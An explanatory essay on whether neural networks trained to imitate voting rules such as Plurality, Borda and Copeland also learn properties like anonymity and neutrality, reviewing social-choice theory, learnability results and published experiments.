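# Do neural networks that learn voting rules learn them for the right reasons?

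## What is a voting rule, and what are the right reasons for its result?

A voting rule is a procedure that turns a group's preferences into a choice of one or more winners. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, has compared such procedures since the eighteenth century, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about which candidate best represents a divided electorate. More recently, computer scientists have trained neural networks to take voters' rankings and output the winners. One motive is that good rules are hard to design by hand for every use, from web search to elections, and a network might find them automatically (Anil and Bao, *Learning to Elect*, 2021). Such a network often agrees with a known rule on most elections. Whether it does so for the right reasons depends on how we define those reasons.

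### Four rules and one election

Each voter ranks all the candidates from best to worst, without ties. A profile is the list of these rankings, one per voter. A voting rule is a function F that assigns each profile P a non-empty set F(P) of winners. If the set has more than one member, the election is a tie.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with an election in which 21 voters rank four candidates.

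| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Plurality elects the candidate whom the most voters rank first. A has 8 first places, B has 7, C has 6 and D has none, so A wins even though the other 13 voters all rank A last.

Borda's rule also counts the lower places. With m candidates, each voter gives m − 1 points to the candidate in first place, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. Seven voters rank B first, nine rank B second and five rank B third, so B gets 3 × 7 + 2 × 9 + 1 × 5 = 44 points. B wins, because C gets 38, A gets 24 and D gets 20. Plurality and Borda are both scoring rules, which give points for each position in a ranking and elect the candidate with the most points. Plurality gives 1 point for first place and 0 for the rest. A scoring rule therefore needs only the positional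 counts, which are the numbers of voters who rank each candidate first, second, third and so on.

Copeland's rule and Maximin start from two-way contests instead. They use the pairwise counts, the number of voters who prefer each candidate to each other candidate:

| Voters who prefer | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 13 | – | 10 | 21 |
| C | 13 | 11 | – | 14 |
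| D | 13 | 0 | 7 | – |

Copeland elects the candidate who wins the most of these contests. C wins three, B two, D one and A none, so C is elected. (Versions of the rule differ in how they score tied contests, but with an odd number of voters no contest can be tied.) Maximin scores each candidate by the votes she gets in her worst contest, and elects the candidate with the highest score. B's worst result is 10 votes, against C; C's is 11, against B; A never gets more than 8; and D gets 0 against B. C has the highest score, so maximin also elects C.

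Copeland and Maximin agree here because C beats every other candidate in a two-way majority vote, which makes C the Condorcet winner. Both rules elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, but sometimes there isn't. Suppose four voters rank the candidates A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Condorcet discovered that majorities can form a cycle like this. Each candidate wins one contest, so Copeland declares a three-way tie. Maximin elects A alone because A's worst result is 4 votes, compared with 3 for B and 2 for C.

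So the 21 ballots produce three different winners under four reasonable rules. The dispute between supporters of the Borda winner and supporters of the Condorcet winner remains open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A network's choice of winner is therefore correct only by the standard of one chosen rule.

### Five axioms and a limit on them

Voting rules that look fair can behave badly, so theorists judge them by axioms, which are precisely stated properties that a rule may have. Five axioms recur in the research on voting networks. Their wording here follows *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025), the most thorough study of the subject.

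- *Anonymity*: if voters exchange ballots among themselves, the winners stay the same. A rule that always elects the favourite of one particular voter violates it.
- *Neutrality*: renaming the candidates renames the winners in the same way and changes nothing else. If all 21 voters swap A and B on their ballots, Plurality must elect B instead of A, and it does.
- *The Condorcet principle*: a Condorcet winner, where one exists, is the only winner. In the 21-voter election this leaves only C.
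- *The Pareto principle*: a candidate loses if every voter prefers some particular rival to her. All 21 voters rank B above D, so D must lose.
- *Independence*: if x wins and y loses, then y also loses in every other profile in which exactly the same voters prefer x to y. Suppose the six voters who rank C first move B above C. None of them has changed the order of A and B, yet B now has 13 first places and takes the Plurality victory from A. Plurality violates independence.

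All four rules satisfy anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle on every profile. Copeland and Maximin also satisfy the Condorcet principle, but the scoring rules do not, and no choice of points would change that. Endriss's *Tutorial on Voting Theory* (2013) proves this with seven voters: three rank A, B, C; two rank B, C, A; one ranks B, A, C; and one ranks C, A, B. A beats each rival by 4 to 3, so the Condorcet principle requires A to win alone. A and B each have three first places, but B has three second places and one third place, while A has two of each. B's total minus A's therefore equals the points for second place minus the points for third. Since second place never earns less than third, A cannot win alone under any scoring rule.

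Independence is much harder to satisfy. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested known rules on random profiles with up to 55 voters and five candidates. They found no violation of independence on 28.5% of the profiles for Plurality, 28.0% for Copeland and 37.2% for Borda. Even Stable Voting, a recent rule that did best among the sixteen they tested, reached only 43.0%.

Arrow's theorem underlies these low figures. In the version relevant here, no voting rule for three or more candidates satisfies anonymity, the Pareto principle and independence together. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the original version in 1951 for procedures that rank all the candidates, and he required only that no single voter be a dictator, rather than anonymity.

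The full proof is long, but if one also assumes neutrality, three voters and three candidates are enough to show the conflict. Suppose the voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A produces the same three ballots, cast by different voters, so anonymity and neutrality together force a three-way tie. Every pair of candidates in this circular profile divides the voters two to one, and both win. By independence, two candidates who divide the three voters two to one in any other profile must either both win or both lose. Now suppose two voters rank A, B, C and the third ranks B, C, A. Everyone prefers B to C, so C loses by the Pareto principle. A and C divide the voters two to one, so A loses as well. A and B also divide them two to one, so B loses too. No candidate wins, which the definition of a voting rule forbids.

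A network can therefore violate an axiom while following its rule correctly. A network that imitates Borda perfectly will often violate independence, because Borda does. But even one violation of anonymity or neutrality means that a network has departed from Borda, which satisfies both.

These two axioms also have names in machine learning. A function is invariant if permuting its input leaves its output unchanged, and equivariant if permuting its input permutes its output in the same way. Write π for a permutation of the voters and σ for a permutation of the candidates. An anonymous rule is invariant under permutations of the voters, so F(π(P)) = F(P), and a neutral rule is equivariant under permutations of the candidates, so F(σ(P)) = σ(F(P)). Invariance would be the wrong requirement for candidates, because a rule that elected A would then have to elect A even after every voter swapped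 A with B.

Both properties matter in designing networks whose input is a set, because the order of a set's elements has no meaning. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a survey of such networks, describes the standard method, which is to transform each element separately and then add the results. The order of the elements doesn't affect the sum. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) applied this idea to voting, with a network that combines the votes invariantly and computes the candidates' scores equivariantly.

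### What a trained network is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To use one as a voting rule, Hornischer and Terzopoulou first encode the profile by turning each place in each ranking into a short row of 0s with a single 1 that marks the candidate in that place. An election with up to 77 voters and seven candidates becomes a list of 3,773 numbers. The network multiplies these by weights, adds them up and applies simple nonlinear functions, layer after layer, until it outputs one number per candidate. It then converts each number into a probability, and the candidates above 0.5 win. Every setting of the weights gives some voting rule, apart from the rare case in which no candidate passes 0.5.

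Training sets the network's weights. Researchers generate random profiles and compute the winners with a known rule, such as Borda. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those winners, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In their first experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou took 15,000 of these steps with 200 profiles each, or three million examples, and their simplest network had about half a million weights. They then measured its accuracy, the share of new test profiles on which it picked the same winners as the rule.

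The examples contain only profiles and winners, not the facts that Borda adds up points and that it doesn't matter which voter cast which ballot. A network may still learn a function with these properties, because such a function fits the examples, but it may instead learn one that lacks them and fits nearly as well.

### Three meanings of "the right reasons"

Hornischer and Terzopoulou took the phrase "for the right reasons" from a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued that a language model cannot learn the meaning of text from text alone. Some models had done well on comprehension tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the test data, and Bender and Koller wanted analyses that would reveal whether "the system performs well for the right reasons". Hornischer and Terzopoulou ask the same about voting networks and answer no, because networks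 with high accuracy break anonymity and neutrality on many profiles.

They describe this result as a disconnect between "mimicking outcomes and reasoning", but "reasoning" is a stronger word than the test supports. Checking an axiom means feeding profiles into the network and comparing the outputs, which shows how the network behaves but not how it arrives at its output. The phrase could mean at least three different claims, and each needs different evidence.

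Saying that a network learned a voting rule for the right reasons can mean three things. The first is that the network obeys the axioms that the rule obeys. The second is that its output depends only on the information that the rule uses, so any two profiles with the same information always receive the same winners. For Plurality, this information is the number of first places each candidate receives, and for Copeland it is the list of who beats whom. The third is that the network's internal computation matches the rule's own. A network trained on Borda, for instance, might contain quantities that behave like the candidates' point totals, and its output might depend on which total is largest.

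High accuracy establishes none of these. Suppose a network for 21 voters and four candidates reproduces Plurality with one exception: when voter 1 submits the ranking D, C, B, A, the network elects D however the others vote. If all rankings are equally likely, voter 1 submits that one in 1 case out of 24, so the network's accuracy is above 95.8%. Yet it treats voter 1 differently from the others. At least one voter has the ranking D, C, B, A in about 59% of profiles. In those profiles, the result depends on whether that ballot belongs to voter 1, unless D is the sole Plurality winner anyway, which happens in at most a quarter of all profiles. Anonymity therefore fails on at least a third of all profiles. The network also uses information that Plurality ignores, because voter 1 can change the winner by swapping the candidates in second and third place, and its computation contains a check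 that has no counterpart in Plurality.

The error rate can be below 5% while the violation rate is above 33% because accuracy requires only one correct answer per profile, whereas anonymity requires the same answer for every order of the voters. A single order that changes the answer counts as a failure. Hornischer and Terzopoulou, who check 50 random orders per profile, point this out and concede that one could therefore read their results as surprisingly good.

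A network can also obey the axioms without using the right information, and vice versa. A network that computes Plurality but breaks ties by counting second places is anonymous, neutral and Paretian, like Plurality, but it depends on more than first places. If it breaks ties alphabetically instead, it needs only the candidates' first-place totals from the ballots, but it violates neutrality.

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Hornischer and Terzopoulou found that Black's rule and Borda chose the same winners on 95.1% of 10,000 random profiles. A network trained on Borda could therefore reach about 95% accuracy while computing Black's rule exactly. It would then satisfy the principles of Black's rule, including the Condorcet principle, which Borda violates.

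If a network gives the same winners as the rule on every possible profile, the two are the same function. Satisfying an axiom and depending on a given kind of information are both properties of functions, so the network satisfies the same axioms as the rule and depends on the same information. Total agreement is hard to establish, however, because 21 voters with 24 possible rankings each can produce about 10²⁹ profiles, far too many to test one by one.

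Even if a network agreed with a voting rule on every election, that would not show how it computes the result. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second way to compute a candidate's Borda score besides adding up her points for positions, which is to add up the votes she receives in all her two-way contests. For B in the 21-voter election, that is 13 against A, 10 against C and 21 against D, or 44 again. The two totals are always equal, because a voter who ranks a candidate in place k out of m gives her m − k points and prefers her to m − k other candidates. One network could use positional counts, another pairwise counts, and a third a vast table of memorised answers, and if all three were correct on every election, their outputs would be identical.

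The claim that a network computes "the way Borda does" is therefore incomplete until we specify which procedure counts as Borda's. The network's procedure matters because tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible elections. If we could check every winner, it would be reasonable to ignore how the network finds them. Evidence that it adds up points and picks the largest total would be a reason to trust it on the untested elections. It would also help explain to a voter why B won.

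## How accurately do networks imitate voting rules?

Recent networks agree with simple rules such as Plurality on about 95% or more of test elections. Some earlier, smaller networks agreed more often with Borda than with the rule they were trained to imitate. Agreement rates depend on the elections used for training and testing, which researchers almost always generate artificially because millions of real elections with complete rankings are not available.

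### How researchers make the training examples

Hornischer and Terzopoulou first pick the numbers of voters and candidates at random, up to 77 voters and seven candidates in their first experiment and up to 55 voters and five candidates in the others. They then draw one ranking per voter from a probability distribution.

The network receives each candidate in a ballot's ranking as a row of 0s with a single 1, a format known as one-hot encoding. With three candidates, the ranking B, C, A becomes 010 001 100. Zeros fill the unused places when an election is smaller than the maximum size. Numbering the candidates 0, 1, 2 would be shorter, but Hornischer and Terzopoulou found that it worked badly.

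The correct answer is also a list of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each winner. If the network gives candidate x the probability p(x), the loss on one profile is the sum of −log p(x) over the winners and −log(1 − p(x)) over the losers. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. For example, a true winner adds about 0.1 if the network gives her a probability of 0.9, but 2.3 if it gives her 0.1.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou use four distributions of rankings:

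- *Impartial Culture*: each voter's ranking is equally likely to be any of the possible ones, independently of the other voters. Theorists use this model widely because it is simple, but it describes an electorate whose members have no opinions in common.
- *Mallows*: the voters' rankings scatter around one reference ranking. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs of candidates that it orders differently from the reference, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. With three candidates and φ = 0.5, a voter submits the reference ranking with probability 38% and its exact reverse with probability 5%. At φ = 1 the model is the same as Impartial Culture.
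- *Urn*: an urn starts with one copy of each of the m! possible rankings. Each voter draws one and puts it back together with α × m! extra copies, so later voters tend to repeat earlier ballots. With three candidates and α = 1, the second voter has a 7 in 12 chance of drawing the first voter's ranking, compared with 1 in 6 under Impartial Culture.
- *Euclidean*: voters and candidates are random points in a plane, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Voters who are close together therefore vote alike.

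The test profiles come from the same distribution as the training profiles, so high accuracy under Impartial Culture doesn't guarantee high accuracy in an electorate with two hostile camps. However, Hornischer and Terzopoulou got similar results when they trained and tested on each of the four distributions in turn.

### What it means for rules to be learnable

*The learnability of voting rules* (Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues, 2009) studies mathematically how many examples are needed to learn a voting rule, for any learning method rather than for neural networks specifically. In its setup, a designer can name the right winner of any election but has no concise description of the rule behind these choices. The learner receives some elections with the designer's answers and must return a rule from a family known to contain the designer's rule, such as the scoring rules.

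"Learnable" here means learnable in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense, which concerns only accuracy. A family of rules is PAC learnable if, for any tolerable error ε and risk of failure δ, some number of examples is always enough for the learner to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that disagrees with the designer's on at most a share ε of profiles. This must hold whatever distribution the profiles come from, as long as the examples and the later elections come from the same one.

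Scoring rules need few examples because each answer directly restricts the possible points. In the 21-voter election described earlier, B has 7 first places, 9 second places and 5 third places, while A has 8 first places and 13 last places. If the designer names B as the winner, B must have more points than A. This requires 7s₁ + 9s₂ + 5s₃ > 8s₁, or 9s₂ + 5s₃ > s₁, where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the points for first, second and third place, and last place earns 0. This one example eliminates Plurality, for which s₂ and s₃ are zero, but not Borda. Each further election adds more inequalities, and linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds points that satisfy all of them.

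Families of voting rules based on pairwise comparisons can be far harder to learn. Procaccia and colleagues studied voting trees, which work like knockout tournaments. Two candidates meet, the majority's choice advances, and the last one left wins. A candidate may enter the tournament at several places, so the trees can be very large.

To compare the two families, Procaccia and colleagues used a measure of richness called the generalized dimension. It is the size of the largest set of elections in which each election can be assigned two possible winners so that, for every way of picking one of the two in each election, some rule in the family elects exactly those candidates. A learner who knows the winners of some of these elections therefore cannot infer which of the two candidates wins in the others. The dimension is at most m for scoring rules with m candidates, and at least 2^k for voting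 trees with 2k + 2 candidates. With 42 candidates, it is thus at most 42 for scoring rules and more than a million for voting trees. By a general theorem, learning a voting tree to 95% accuracy with a risk of failure below 25% would then require at least 1.3 million examples. If the trees have few entry places, however, the number of examples needed grows only moderately with the number of candidates.

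The theorems concern how hard it is to identify an unknown member of a family of rules, so they don't show that Copeland or Maximin is hard to learn. A learner that already knew the rule was Copeland would need no examples. Maximin is not even a voting tree, because it depends on the size of majorities as well as on who wins.

Every scoring rule treats all voters alike (anonymity) and all candidates alike (neutrality), except possibly in how it breaks exact ties. A learner restricted to scoring rules therefore has both properties, with the same exception, even if it picks slightly wrong points. An ordinary neural network can represent a much larger set of functions, most of which have neither property. However, Procaccia and colleagues proved that in large elections nearly all conceivable voting rules have no close approximation among the scoring rules or the small voting trees.

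### Early experiments and the drift towards Borda

Some rules are easy to state but slow to compute, which is a practical reason to imitate them. Kemeny's rule finds the ranking of all candidates that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots, and elects the candidate at the top. Twenty candidates can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Dodgson's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. *Predicting the Winners of Borda, Kemeny and Dodgson Elections with Supervised Machine Learning* (Kujawska, Slavkovik and Rückmann, 2020) covers both rules, and Borda for comparison, in elections with 20 candidates and 25 voters. Several learning methods were tested, only one of which was a neural network, and the best accuracy from any of them was 99% for Borda, 85% for Kemeny and 89% for Dodgson.

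In *Voting* (working paper 2020, journal article 2022), Burka, Puppe and colleagues asked instead which known rule a trained network most resembles. They used Impartial Culture with three to five candidates and 7, 9 or 11 voters. Some networks learned from Borda winners, some from Plurality winners, and others from Condorcet winners, using only profiles that had one. For each set of examples, the researchers trained five networks, took the majority's choice, and counted a match whenever that choice was among a given rule's winners. This is more lenient than the accuracy used elsewhere here, which requires the whole set of winners to be right.

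With three candidates, seven voters and 1,000 training profiles, the results were as follows.

| Training examples | Matches Borda | Matches Copeland | Matches Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda winners | 96.5% | 93.6% | 86.1% |
| Condorcet winners | 94.4% | 96.1% | 86.8% |
| Plurality winners | 95.6% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

The networks trained on Plurality winners matched Borda on over 95% of profiles but matched Plurality on only 86%. They were no closer to Plurality than the networks trained without Plurality winners. With five candidates and 11 voters, they matched Plurality on only 53% of profiles, while the networks trained on Borda or Condorcet winners matched it on 63%.

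Plurality is perhaps the simplest voting rule, so it seems odd that a network has such difficulty learning it. Burka and colleagues suggest that the ballots contain a lot of information that Plurality doesn't use, and that their network's structure suits the "linear" structure of Borda.

The way they encoded the ballots can make the second suggestion more exact. For each pair of candidates, a ballot supplied a 1 or a 0 to show which of the two the voter preferred, rather than a one-hot encoding. A candidate's Borda points from a ballot are the number of rivals ranked below her, so a weighted sum of these inputs gives her Borda total. First places are harder to extract. A is first on a three-candidate ballot only if the voter prefers A to both B and C, and no weighted sum of the comparisons expresses this condition exactly.

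Suppose that a network could use only a weighted sum to predict whether A wins, and that all rankings are equally likely. If the rule behind the examples is anonymous, the best sum gives every voter the same weight. If the rule is also neutral, the sum gives equal weight to the comparisons of A with each of her rivals, and no weight to comparisons between two rivals, because swapping those rivals makes no difference to A. The sum is then a constant plus a multiple of A's Borda total, so the best linear imitation of any reasonable anonymous and neutral rule, in this encoding, elects the Borda winner. A network with nonlinear layers can do better than a weighted sum, but it must learn from the data how the rule differs from Borda, and 1,000 profiles may not be enough.

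This account would explain why the drift towards Borda appeared for different training rules, and it fits the effect of sample size. For networks trained on Condorcet winners with 11 voters, Burka and colleagues found that Borda was the closest rule up to about 400 training profiles with three candidates and about 1,100 with four, after which Copeland was closer. With four candidates and 3,000 profiles, the networks matched Copeland on 97.2% of test profiles and Borda on 91.3%. With five candidates, Borda was still ahead at 3,000 profiles, but only by 89.2% to 88.4%. For networks trained on Plurality, Borda stayed ahead at every sample size up to the largest, 3,000. Adding a layer made little difference.

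Burka and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that Borda is generally superior, though they consider it a serious contender for the best voting rule. The results are poor support even for this weaker claim. If the drift comes from small samples and from inputs that make Borda easy to compute, it has no bearing on whether Borda is a good way to choose a winner.

Later work found no such trouble with Plurality. Hornischer and Terzopoulou used one-hot encoding and up to three million examples, and found that Plurality was the easiest of their three rules to learn and Copeland the hardest. They separately trained networks on 90,000 profiles labelled by Plurality, with up to 55 voters and five candidates. On unseen profiles, average accuracy was 95.0% for a plain layered network, 97.0% for a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, and 98.8% for a network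 that averages over the voters. Anil and Bao's networks, which also treat all voters alike, imitated Plurality, Borda and Copeland almost perfectly when they had enough data.

These results don't show which change removed the drift. One-hot encoding lets a weighted sum count first places directly, but the later networks were also larger and trained on many more examples. Some drift may also remain, because Hornischer and Terzopoulou compared each network only with the rule it was trained on, and its remaining errors could still favour the Borda winner. Their plain network trained on Plurality elected the Condorcet winner more often than Plurality does, as a network drifting towards Borda would. But the one trained on Borda also elected the Condorcet winner more often than Borda does, which such a drift cannot explain.

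### Known rules agree on most elections

Other pairs of rules, besides Black's rule and Borda, also agree on most elections, so even 95% accuracy is weak evidence of which rule a network has learned. Hornischer and Terzopoulou compared other pairs on the same 10,000 profiles, drawn from Impartial Culture. The table shows how often four of the rules gave exactly the same winners.

| | Stable Voting | Borda | Copeland |
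|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 95.7% | 95.1% | 90.6% |
| Stable Voting | – | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Borda | – | – | 85.7% |

The rates were nearly the same under the other three distributions, where Black's rule and Borda agreed on 95.3% to 95.4% of profiles, and Copeland and Borda agreed on about 86.2%.

Some of this agreement is probably trivial. If Hornischer and Terzopoulou generated these profiles as they did their training data, with one to five candidates, then about 40% of the elections had only one or two candidates, and the rules in the table cannot differ on those. Copeland and Borda would then disagree on about 24% of the remaining profiles, compared with 14% of all profiles, and Black's rule and Borda on about 8%, compared with 5%. These easy elections also raise the networks' accuracy. A network that makes no mistakes with one or two candidates and has 95% accuracy overall is wrong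 on about 8% of elections with three or more.

Copeland differs from Borda on 14.3% of profiles, so a network that differs from Borda on 5% must differ from Copeland on at least 9.3%, and therefore has not learned Copeland. But Black's rule differs from Borda on only 4.9%, so the same network could differ from Black's rule on anywhere from 0.1% to 9.9% of profiles, and we can't tell from its accuracy whether it is closer to Borda or to Black's rule.

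Higher accuracy narrows the range, but slowly. A network with 99% accuracy is certainly closer to Borda than to Black's rule, but all its errors could fall on the 4.9% of profiles where the two rules differ. It would then match Black's rule on about a fifth of those profiles.

Lenient scoring makes the problem worse. Copeland often declares ties. On 98.2% of the profiles, every winner under Black's rule also won under Copeland, but the two rules chose identical sets of winners on only 90.6%. By the criterion of Burka and colleagues, a network that computed Black's rule perfectly would thus match Copeland on about 98% of profiles.

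An earlier version of their experiment shows how misleading the overall figure can be. In *And the winner is ... Chevalier de Borda*, Burka, Puppe and colleagues trained networks on Condorcet winners with three candidates and 11 voters. The networks matched Copeland, which always elects the Condorcet winner, on 91.4% of test profiles. The Condorcet and Borda winners were different candidates in roughly 2% to 6% of profiles across the settings they examined. On those profiles, the networks chose the Condorcet winner 18.7% of the time and the Borda winner the other 81.3%.

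The result depended on the details of the training. With seven voters instead of 11, the networks chose the Condorcet winner on 76.8% of the disputed profiles. In the 2020 version, which used different software, the networks for 11 voters matched Copeland on 97.6% of all profiles. In the earlier run, the networks were trained only on Condorcet winners and matched Copeland on more than 90% of profiles. But they usually failed to elect the Condorcet winner when the Borda winner was a different candidate.

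## Do accurate networks respect the principles behind the rule?

Accurate networks respect some principles and violate others. Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained networks on the winners under Plurality, Borda and Copeland, and found that even accurate networks violated neutrality on many profiles. Two of their three architectures also violated anonymity, which the third cannot violate. None of the networks violated the Pareto principle. In the clearest case, a network imitated Plurality with 95.4% accuracy but failed the neutrality test on 19.5% of profiles. The neutrality test is much stricter than the accuracy test, so these two figures are not directly comparable.

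### Three architectures

The experiment used 36 networks, one for each combination of three architectures, three rules and the four distributions described earlier. The elections had up to 77 voters and seven candidates. The architectures differ mainly in how they handle the voters.

The plain network, or multi-layer perceptron, receives the profile as one list of 3,773 numbers, 49 for each voter. Each number has a separate weight for each of the 128 units in the first layer, so each voter's ballot has 6,272 weights of its own. Together these make up 96% of the network's weights. An anonymous network must treat a ballot the same way wherever it appears in the list, and this network can learn to do so only through training. The weights are trained unevenly because the number of voters varies at random. Those for voter 1 affect the result in every example, but those for voter 77 do so in only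 one example out of 77.

The convolutional network takes the profile as an image, with a column for each voter and a row for each place in the ranking. Small filters slide across this grid, some covering five neighbouring places on one ballot and others covering the same place on five neighbouring ballots. Each filter uses the same weights everywhere, so the early layers treat voters more uniformly, but the later layers again have separate weights for separate parts of the grid. The filters also detect patterns among neighbouring ballots, although the order of the ballots is arbitrary. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried placing similar ballots together, but this did not reliably help.

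Hornischer and Terzopoulou call the third architecture a word embedding classifier, because it treats each ranking as a word and the profile as a sentence. Word2vec, an algorithm from language processing, gives each word a list of numbers that depends on the words occurring near it. Here, each ranking gets 200 numbers. The network averages these lists over all the voters and passes the result through further layers. The order of the voters cannot affect an average, so the network is anonymous by design.

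This architecture is not neutral by design. Each of the 5,913 possible rankings of one to seven candidates has its own list of numbers, and nothing in the architecture connects the list for A, B, C with the list for B, A, C. In all three architectures, each candidate also has a separate output unit with its own 129 weights. Training treats the candidates unevenly too, because candidate 1 is in every election, while candidate 7 is only in elections with seven candidates, which make up one seventh of the examples.

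### How the axiom tests work

For each axiom, Hornischer and Terzopoulou drew 400 profiles to which the axiom applies, from the same distribution as the training profiles. To test anonymity, they randomly reordered each profile's voters 50 times and checked that the network's winners stayed the same. To test neutrality, they randomly renamed the candidates 50 times and checked that the winners changed names accordingly. A profile passes only if all 50 checks succeed.

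Neither test uses the correct winners, so a network that always elected the candidate with the fewest first-place votes would pass both, even though it would imitate Plurality very poorly.

Testing the Condorcet and Pareto principles requires only one output per profile, because the winners show whether the network violated them. To test independence, the researchers took each pair of a winner and a loser and built 256 variants of the profile in which every voter kept those two in the same order. The profile fails if the loser wins in any variant.

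A satisfaction rate of 95% thus means something different for each axiom. Errors on a few profiles will only slightly lower a network's rate on the Condorcet principle, where it has one chance to fail, but may greatly lower its rate on neutrality, where it has 50. Hornischer and Terzopoulou remark that the results are better for the other axioms than for anonymity and neutrality, but part of this difference comes from the tests.

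The pass rates for anonymity and neutrality are also upper estimates, because the axioms require the right behaviour under every permutation. With seven candidates, there are 5,040 ways to assign the names. If 1% of them change the result, a profile still has a 61% chance of passing 50 random checks. One profile in seven also has only a single candidate, so it cannot fail. Excluding these profiles raises the neutrality failure rate from 19.5% to about 23%.

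The measured neutrality rate of 80.5% comes from 400 profiles, so its standard error is 2 percentage points. It is compatible with a rate between about 77% and 84% on a much larger sample. This range doesn't account for differences between training runs, and the main results come from one run per network.

### Results for the five axioms

The table compares the networks with the rules they imitated, under Impartial Culture. A loss means the network satisfied the axiom on fewer profiles than the rule did. Hornischer and Terzopoulou found similar results for the other three distributions.

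| Axiom | Plain network | Convolutional network | Averaging network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Large loss | Large loss | No loss, by design |
| Neutrality | Large loss, usually larger than for anonymity | Large loss, usually larger than for anonymity | Large loss |
| Pareto | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Condorcet | Above Plurality and Borda, slightly below Copeland | Below Plurality, no gain over Borda, slightly below Copeland | Above Plurality, no gain over Borda, slightly below Copeland |
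| Independence | Close to Plurality and Borda, above Copeland | Close to Plurality, above Borda and Copeland | Close to Plurality and Borda, above Copeland |

The perfect Pareto results are less impressive than they seem. Under Impartial Culture, n voters all agree about a given pair of candidates with probability 2/2ⁿ. Seven candidates form 21 pairs, so at most 4.1% of profiles with ten voters contain a unanimous pair, and at most 0.004% of those with 20 voters do. Nearly all of the 400 test profiles must therefore have had ten voters or fewer. Larger electorates have unanimous pairs more often under the other distributions, such as Mallows, so the good results there are stronger evidence.

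A network would also have to make a large mistake to violate the Pareto principle. If every voter ranks x above y, then y has no first-place votes, and y's Borda total is lower than x's by at least one point per voter. Candidate y also has a lower Copeland score than x, because x beats y and every candidate y beats. A network that confuses candidates with nearly equal scores may still never elect one as far behind as y.

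The Condorcet gains need more care, because at least one is larger than the network's accuracy allows. For one network trained on Plurality, apparently the plain one, Hornischer and Terzopoulou report an accuracy of 97.2% and a Condorcet rate of 79.75%, which is 6.5 points above Plurality's own 73.25%. The network differs from Plurality on 2.8% of all profiles. More than half of all profiles have a Condorcet winner, so even if the network chose that winner every time it differed from Plurality, its Condorcet rate could be at most 5.6 points higher. Chance must account for some of the gain, most likely because the researchers scored the rule and the network on different random profiles.

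Some of the gain may still be real, and the drift towards Borda that Burka and colleagues found could explain it. But a gain of this size in one training run is weak evidence of such a drift.

Satisfying an axiom more often than the target rule does is no sign that a network has understood the rule. The networks trained on Copeland satisfied independence more often than Copeland does only because their outputs sometimes differed from Copeland's. These errors may have brought them closer to rules such as Borda or Black's, which satisfy independence more often than Copeland. Hornischer and Terzopoulou also warn that their independence figures vary a lot from sample to sample.

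### From errors to violations

Anonymity and neutrality are different, because all three rules satisfy them on every profile. Any violation by the network therefore involves an error somewhere.

If a network N matches the rule F on both a profile P and the profile σ(P), where σ renames the candidates, then N(σ(P)) = F(σ(P)) = σ(F(P)) = σ(N(P)). The middle step holds because F is neutral. The network can therefore fail this test of neutrality only if it is wrong about P, σ(P) or both.

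Let e be the network's error rate, and suppose that the distribution treats all candidates alike. Each profile is then as likely as any renamed version of it, so the network is also wrong about σ(P) with probability e. The probability that it is wrong about at least one of the two profiles is at most 2e. With e = 4.6%, one random renaming can change the result on at most 9.2% of profiles.

Impartial Culture, the urn model and the Euclidean model all treat the candidates alike. Mallows does so only if the reference ranking is random. If the reference ranking always put candidate 1 first, the renamed profiles would look unlike the training profiles, and the network could make many more errors on them. The same bound holds for anonymity under all four distributions, including the urn model, where the order of the ballots does not affect the probability of the list.

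The observed failure rate of 19.5% is more than twice the 9.2% bound for a single renaming, which is possible because the test uses 50 renamings. The same reasoning gives a bound of 51e for 51 versions of a profile (the original and 50 renamed ones). At an error rate of e = 4.6%, this is more than 100%, so it places no limit on the failure rate. Accuracy alone would guarantee a pass rate of 95% only if the error rate were below about 0.1%.

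A more useful comparison is with a network that makes errors at random. Suppose it has a 4.6% chance of error on each version of each profile, independently of the others, and that a profile passes only if the network is right about every version tested. (A profile could also pass if the network were wrong in the same way each time, but this would rarely happen by chance.) The pass rate then depends strongly on the number of candidates, because elections with few candidates have few different versions.

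| Candidates | Possible versions | Different versions tested, on average | Pass rate with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 24 | 21 | 37% |
| 5 | 120 | 42 | 14% |
| 6 | 720 | 49 | 10% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 51 | 9% |

All seven numbers of candidates are equally likely in the test, so the average pass rate would be 48%. The real network passed on 80.5% of profiles, which is more than 30 points higher and far beyond the sampling error of 2 points.

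The errors therefore cluster. Some profiles produce errors under many different names, and most produce hardly any. This is probably because some profiles are much harder than others with the same number of candidates. A moderate rise in difficulty with the number of candidates wouldn't explain the 80% pass rate. If the error rate grew steadily from zero with one candidate to 9.2% with seven, the average would still be 4.6%, and independent errors would give a pass rate of about 47%. To reach 80% this way, nearly all errors would have to fall on the very largest elections.

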